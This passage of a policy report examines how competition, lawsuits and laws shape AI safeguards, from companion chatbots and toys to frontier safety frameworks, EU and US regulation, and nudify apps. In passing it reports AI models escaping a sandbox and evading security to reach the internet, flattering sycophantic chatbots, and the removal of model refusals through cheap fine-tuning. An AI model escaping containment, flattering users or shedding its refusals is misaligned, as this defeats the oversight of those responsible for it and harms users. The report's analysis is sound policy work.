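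*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, objects that the ban applies no matter how good a toy's safeguards are. Kumma's improvement partly supports this objection. However, PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, also worries about how an artificial friend might affect a small child over many years, and better filters wouldn't resolve that concern. California may also struggle to enforce the ban against foreign sellers, as the FDA has with vapes, unless the big online shops cooperate.

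### Companion apps and whose models they use

A companion chatbot keeps up a relationship with its user over many conversations. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi sell characters that act as a friend, lover, mentor or therapist. About half of American teenagers have used companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

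Character.AI and Replika don't depend on a single supplier. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI and trained its original models. After Google hired them back in 2024 and licensed the technology, the company began using more models from other developers. Replika used OpenAI's GPT-3 for a while in 2020, then moved to its own models. OpenAI's usage policy therefore did little to constrain either company, and a ban like the one on FoloToy would not have stopped them.

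Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. Replika's chief executive claimed 30 million users in 2024, but that counts everyone who ever signed up.

Replika's users also strongly resisted a new safeguard. In February 2023, Replika stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop handling Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. Many users were furious, and some said they had lost a partner. The next month, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before the change, without first having to lose them to a competitor.

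Economic models such as Tsoy's assume that companies gain from making a product safer for its users. Companion apps may be an exception, because users can enjoy what harms them. The committee's analysis cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. But users trusted the flattering models more and wanted to use them again. An app that contradicts its users when it should may therefore lose some of them to a more flattering app.

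### Lawsuits over harm to minors

The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide, sued Character.AI over what she described as an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In Colorado, the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged her isolation before her death. A Texas family alleged that the chatbots had encouraged their autistic son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be justified.

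In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which some families had also sued, agreed to settle the Setzer case and several others, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was responsible. But the lawsuits had already led Character.AI to announce, in October 2025, that it would bar users under 18 from its chatbots. The company said that fewer than a tenth of its users were minors, so the ban probably hurt its business less than it would have hurt a company with a younger audience.

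ChatGPT, the largest supplier's own product, faces the same accusations as the startups' products despite its safeguards. The committee listed eight cases in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence by a teenager or young adult. Two involved Character.AI and six involved ChatGPT. One of the six was the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine in California, whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning it. Most of these claims are still unproven, and we can't tell from the list which product is more dangerous because ChatGPT has many times more users than Character.AI.

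In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. Such an inquiry collects information and doesn't punish anyone. The Center for American Progress had asked the FTC to use the same power to find out what suppliers require of app builders. That information would have been more useful for cases like FoloToy's. In a December 2025 letter, 42 state attorneys general asked a wider group of companies, including Replika, Nomi and most of the large suppliers, to test chatbots for safety before release and to have plans for recalling any that can't be made safe.

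US senators have also pressed the FTC about toys, complaining in a March 2026 letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that some toymakers had collected children's data without the parental consent that federal law requires. Doing so breaks an existing law, but a company whose toy bear talks about knives may only be breaking its supplier's policy.

### What California requires of companion chatbots

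California passed the first of its companion chatbot laws, SB 243, in October 2025. It applies to the company that offers the chatbot to users, whether or not that company trained the model. The company must:

- have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the procedure;
- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
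- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

The duties towards minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, so a company that never asks has fewer duties. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Companies' first annual reports to the state aren't due until July 2027, so outsiders have little information yet on how well they comply.

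CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) explains that child advocates had preferred a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The two dropped it after other advocates criticised them for bypassing the legislature.

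The legislature then passed SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use a chatbot and requires the company to alert parents when it detects a threat of self-harm. The version the Assembly committee considered in July set the limits at an hour per conversation and two hours a day. That version also let public prosecutors seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, compared with $1,000 under SB 243.

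OpenAI supported SB 1119, although the law exposes it to new lawsuits. The company already had parental controls, so it probably has less to change than a small companion app does. American Innovators Network, a startup lobbying group, complained that the bill would cost startups disproportionately. A sensible law can have that effect, since a risk assessment costs about as much to write for a thousand users as for a million, and a child who talks to a small company's chatbot needs just as much protection.

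### Erotica in ChatGPT and Grok

If competition from startups were weakening large companies' rules on sexual content, we would expect those companies to start offering such content themselves. xAI was the first to do so, in July 2025, when it added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious anime character that could talk about sex. It released the companions to paying subscribers first, which suggests that it hoped the feature would help sell subscriptions.

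OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to disapprove. When an interviewer asked him that August for a decision that was good for the world but not for winning, he mentioned that ChatGPT had no sexual avatar. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. OpenAI postponed the launch more than once.

In the announcement, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT very restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for everyone else, and that adults should be treated as adults. He didn't mention competitors, but the timing and his remark in August make it plausible that xAI's companions also influenced him. xAI trains its own models and is one of the largest AI companies, so that would be one model supplier copying another.

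The evidence that startups influenced him is weaker. Replika was selling erotic role-play by early 2023, and OpenAI still banned romantic chatbots from its store a year later. Replika and Character.AI may have shown the model suppliers how many people wanted such products, as Kalshi did for the sportsbooks, but OpenAI responded far more slowly than FanDuel and DraftKings did.

Over the same period, most of these companies added protections for teenagers, which the committee attributes to lawsuits and growing concern about children. OpenAI let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and get a warning if the system detects acute distress. Meta added parental controls and limited which characters teenagers can talk to, and Google tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini. Character.AI became stricter about access for minors than OpenAI, which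 still lets teenagers use ChatGPT.

A company can have looser rules for adults and tighter ones for minors if it can tell the two groups apart. If its age check is unreliable, teenagers get the adult version, including any erotica it offers. xAI added a Kids Mode to Grok in August 2025, a month after launching its companions, with a PIN to stop children from turning the filters off. Kids Mode only protects children whose parents have set it up, so a child who installs the app alone doesn't get the filters.

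## Whether leading AI developers loosen their own safeguards when rivals do

The largest AI companies seem to have influenced each other's rules on adult content. Such influence would matter far more for the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon or hack into a power company. Most of these safeguards began as company policy, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a rival's behaviour could change what they do.

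### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling models that could do severe harm. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each threshold, and prepares to pause if those protections aren't ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model.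 A model reaches the Critical threshold if it helps an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, and OpenAI promised to stop developing such a model until it had worked out which safeguards would be adequate.

An internal safety group advises on these decisions, but OpenAI's leaders make them, with oversight from a committee of its board.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 framework also covers the case where another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote when it announced the framework that it "may adjust our requirements" in response. It would first have to confirm the situation rigorously. It could then weaken its safeguards only if it acknowledged the change publicly, stayed more protective than the rival, and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that such a release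 would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could help. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival constrains it little if the rival has published its model's weights, because anyone can strip the refusals from a downloaded model. OpenAI could loosen its own rules a long way and still be stricter. The limit on overall risk would then be the main constraint, but OpenAI could argue that criminals who already have a similar model gain little from another. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change under this clause.

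Developers sometimes loosen parts of a framework for other reasons. In the same version, OpenAI removed political persuasion from its list of tracked risks because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect and it dropped a commitment to pause development and release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, regardless of what other companies did.

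The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or one that is a sign that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
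|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

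The last row follows from the first two and is where competition would put the most pressure on a careful company. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet, which means it loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

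The new policy still discourages a race in some ways. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models are dangerous too, it must publish a comparison with those competitors. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve it. Anthropic also agreed to try to copy any better safeguard a competitor uses if it can do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

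The revision also kept Anthropic's current protection against amateur weapon-makers, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it will maintain or strengthen these filters and expects to do so regardless of what other developers do. So far, it has mainly loosened its promise to delay future models.

Google DeepMind and Meta had also taken other companies into account in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's strictest category was for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that added nothing to what people could already get elsewhere would have been easier to release.

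Laws may make these promises harder to loosen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Its rules for accepting risk make no exception, even if a rival is careless. OpenAI was also rewriting its older framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the 2025 clause may not remain.

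### Which rivals the companies mean

OpenAI's clause is about other "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic's promises concern competitors that have, or will soon have, a model that can do its researchers' jobs. A startup that rents a model for a companion app or a talking bear fits neither description, and if it rents through an API, it is a customer rather than a competitor.

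In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He also opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

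A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 showed how quickly a large rival can step in. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so the refusal may have attracted many small customers despite losing a very large one.

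The documents therefore support the idea that large developers put pressure on each other's safeguards, but they offer no direct evidence that small firms do. The lack of evidence doesn't completely rule out pressure from small firms, since a company would probably rather talk about a race with China than admit that it worries about a startup like Abliteration.

Small firms could also have an indirect effect by paying rival developers for access to their models, which helps fund the next ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose models Abliteration uses, are the kind of rivals that OpenAI's clause describes. But nobody has measured how much of these companies' revenue from model access comes from startups, or how much comes from customers who want fewer safeguards rather than a lower price.

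### Restricted releases and pauses in 2026

Competition does not always lead to looser safeguards. Several of the most important decisions leading AI companies made in 2026 kept or strengthened theirs.

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, giving up sales of a model that was well ahead of its rivals at exploiting software flaws. Such a lead makes restraint easier because customers can't get the same capability elsewhere. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with additional safeguards.

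OpenAI slowed its AI training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that uses computing power for monitoring has less for customers or for its next model.

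A longer interruption followed in September, when a research model got around OpenAI's security and gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

No such incident prompted the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He may extend the delay if the work falls short, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better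 filters against misuse.

The company had listed its shares 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion, Ortutay reports. That gave it new shareholders to please, but also plenty of money to absorb a delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, pointed out that Anthropic was also giving up some work on its models' abilities by moving a significant number of researchers to safety.

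These decisions show that a leading company can accept some competitive disadvantage for safety, but most of them don't show how it would respond to the pressure that a startup like Abliteration might create. The training pauses mainly protect against a model misbehaving or being stolen. App builders don't train frontier models, so they can't attract customers by skipping those protections. Anthropic's pause on new releases is better evidence because it concerns misuse by customers.

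Companies can also copy each other's stricter practices. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few employees do this, he says, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes others to go faster.

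### How much the training delay slows things down

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the delay holds up only one stage of training while Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

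Anthropic's second measure, which could do more, is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. AI already does a good deal of this research, so the wait could slow progress each time a better model appears. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimates are all very uncertain.

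Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland are measuring different things. A model released six weeks late could cost Anthropic a lot of sales even if the most dangerous abilities arrive almost on schedule. The extra weeks could also prevent a theft or an accident, a benefit Lifland's estimate doesn't include.

Lifland wants a much longer pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and America's lead over China is nowhere near that long.

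### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they don't want to hold back alone. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, OpenAI's Sam Altman was hinting at a safety pact with other developers (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). He accepted that a greater focus on safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

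On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Amodei instead asked for legislation that would require testing, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training or release.

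Such rules would make companies' safety promises more credible to each other, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, but the largest companies can most easily afford the tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions to slow down. An outsider could check whether companies were keeping to a shared limit, whereas Anthropic can end its own delay whenever it decides the work is good enough.

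### Whether restraint is pointless once an open model catches up

The usual argument against keeping safeguards is that refusing a dangerous request only sends the person to another model. Suppose 100 criminals ask Claude for help with an attack and Claude refuses them all. If an open-weight model is as good and as easy to use, all 100 can get the same help there. Anthropic's safeguards have then prevented nothing, and they have annoyed legitimate customers whose harmless requests were refused by mistake.

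In practice, some of the 100 criminals would give up, because the largest open models are hard to run and usually less capable than the best closed ones. If 30 gave up, the refusal would still prevent 30 attacks. The argument gets stronger as open models become easier to use, but it applies only to abilities that open models already have, so it gives a company no reason to remove safeguards from a model that can do more.

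The other reply is that a few months can be valuable. Defenders had Mythos Preview for four to five months before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at attacking browsers, and found thousands of flaws in that time. But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and many owners are slow to install updates.

This reply supports restricted releases better than training delays. A restricted release gives defenders a tool that attackers lack. When Anthropic postpones training, nobody gets the new model, so defenders gain no head start, and rivals a few months behind have time to catch up. The delay can still make the eventual model safer.

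A few months' delay would do much less to prepare people for a new disease than for a new way to break into a browser. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer, and nobody can start on one for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Amodei writes in an earlier essay that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that Mythos Preview revealed.

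## Whom AI laws bind: the model's supplier, the app builder or the host

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for laws that would apply to every frontier developer. A startup that builds on another company's model isn't a frontier developer, so those laws would reach it only through its supplier. The same is true of the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States. Laws against fake nude images, however, can apply to almost anyone who makes or spreads such images.

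### What the EU requires of suppliers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, and another for products built on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, images or video. Its supplier must:

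- keep technical documents for regulators;
- give app builders separate documents on what the model can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it has no base there.

Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test their models by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others.

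A supplier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the documents or appoint the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk or if the supplier charges for it. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), so their models probably wouldn't qualify.

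These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order suppliers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, suppliers have until August 2027 to comply. A withdrawal order should work well against a model that customers reach through an API, but not against copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

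### When a startup becomes a supplier

A startup that alters a model can take on the supplier's duties if the alteration is large enough. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, a startup that can't find out or estimate that figure should instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

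Suppose a startup wants to sell an uncensored chatbot in France. It starts with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, and trains it on 50 million tokens of examples in which a chatbot answers questions that DeepSeek's chatbot would refuse. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

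- **Original training:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Threshold (one third):** ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- **The startup's alteration:** 6 × 37 billion × 50 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

The startup has used about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train on almost 5 trillion tokens to cross it, so it is still legally an app builder, even though it has removed the model's refusals.

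The threshold is meant to protect ordinary businesses. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European companies modify existing models and shouldn't be "unduly burdened" for small changes. That makes sense for a company teaching a model to answer questions about its own products, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional report's estimate that cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400.

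As an app builder, the startup must still tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Stricter rules will apply to "high-risk" products, such as software for choosing job applicants, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July delayed many of these rules until 2027 and 2028. Neither set of rules requires a general chatbot to refuse to write malware.

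### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to the largest developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue, for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
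| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Companies above both the revenue and computing thresholds must publish a safety framework and follow it. California also places lighter duties on developers that train models this large but have less revenue. A startup that rents a model, or alters one as in the French example, uses far too little computing power for either law to apply. The laws may not cover the supplier either, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the computing threshold.

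Neither law lists requests that a model must refuse. But California requires a large developer that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic could still loosen their safeguards in response to a rival, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC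 sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

The pressure may have worked in Colorado. The state's 2024 law covered companies that develop or use AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would have reached many app builders. xAI, a large model supplier, and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado and the EU have both retreated from rules on app builders before those rules took full effect, while the EU's rules for model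 suppliers went ahead.

Congress has not settled the question either. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill has the same 10²⁶ threshold as the state laws and would make the very largest developers hire licensed outside auditors.

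The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still regulate app builders and protect children, so companion chatbot laws such as SB 243 would probably survive.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. If Congress required companies to report incidents within a week, that rule would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January, when Democrats take control of the House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objects to blocking state laws for as long as three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a conference on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption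 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Laws against fake nude images

A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A small firm can build one from an open-weight image model. The firm would lose all its business if it protected the person in the picture, who usually isn't the customer. Lawmakers have responded by banning a harmful act rather than setting a threshold for the model, though they disagree about which act to ban.

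The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the law doesn't forbid making and keeping a fake image of an adult, or selling the app that produced it.

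Britain had already banned sharing intimate deepfakes without consent. In February 2026 it also became a crime to make one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The government added an offence of making or supplying tools designed to create such images to its Crime and Policing Bill.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies from selling, supplying or using AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. General image generators need adequate safeguards against producing such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), so a company can't avoid the ban just by calling its product a photo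 editor. The AI Act doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal reasons, leaving them to national criminal law.

This ban treats competitors much more equally than the EU's rules for suppliers do. It applies to both xAI and a two-person startup that has altered an open-weight model, regardless of who trained the model or how much computing power the alteration took.

### The lawsuit against the websites

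In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had closed or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. The lawsuit relied on existing state law, including a ban on unfair business practices, so the city didn't need a new AI statute.

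Other sites continued to do well. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 85 nudify sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Meta also struggled to keep advertisements for the CrushAI app off Facebook and Instagram. It removed them repeatedly, but new ones appeared, and it then sued the Hong Kong company behind the app. Like sellers of unauthorised vapes, these sellers can start again under another name at very little cost.

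### Grok and its rivals

xAI was much easier to find. It trained Grok, ran the Grok app and owned the social network X, so it was the supplier, the app builder and the platform all at once. In late December 2025, X let users ask Grok to edit other people's photographs, and many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

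Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which angered critics further because it seemed to make the abuse a paid feature. Less than a week later xAI said it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

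The new safeguard was unreliable. Reuters reporters got sexualised images from Grok in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, even when they told it the person hadn't consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. Nudify apps had been attracting millions of visitors for at least two years, and most leading AI companies still hadn't copied them, which is some evidence that these companies don't imitate less restricted rivals. Public anger over Grok also led to stricter laws and faster action in Britain.

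Fake nudes are an unusually easy target for this kind of law because making a sexual image of a real person without their consent is almost never acceptable, whereas hacking code has legitimate uses. European law already prohibits selling programs designed mainly for computer crime if the seller intends that use. That ban could apply to a chatbot sold openly to fraudsters, but a company such as Abliteration, which markets its models to security testers, would have a good defence.

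### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Even an anonymous website needs other companies to keep it running. Indicator found that 62 of 85 nudify sites used hosting or related services from Amazon or Cloudflare. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sharing fake pornography, closed in May 2025 after one of its service providers cut it off and it lost data.

Payment companies have influence too. Civitai is a website where people share image models, many of them altered from open-weight models. Under pressure from payment companies, it banned models meant to imitate real people that same month, but its card processor dropped it anyway. In August, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies and search engines to do more against sellers of fake pornography. Some sellers take cryptocurrency instead, but that is likely to put off casual customers.

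Under California's AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, a company that keeps serving a fake-pornography site for 30 days after receiving evidence against the site can be presumed to be knowingly helping it. Companies don't have to inspect every website in advance, so the duty to act is fairly light for a small host.

App stores have been less consistent. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in images. Apple removed 28 and Google suspended 31. Apple later readmitted two after their developers changed them. That same month three senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok, but the apps stayed. App stores may enforce rules better against startups than against large companies, because a store loses little by removing an obscure app, while removing X would anger millions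 of people.

None of this deals with someone who downloads an altered model and runs it at home. An article on the security policy website War on the Rocks argues that someone should be responsible for any harm from hosting open-weight models, but warns that liability for American hosts would drive the most sophisticated attackers abroad. The warning matters less for nudify apps, whose customers mostly want something quick and easy, than for hacking, where a few skilled people can do great damage.

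### Proposals on Chinese open-weight models

Bot Mutiny describes a report on American companies that use Chinese models, published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. Airbnb runs altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, one of which runs an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer service exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an outside developer recognised it. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost at once. The parts of the report reviewed for Bot Mutiny contain no accusation that any of the three companies broke the law.

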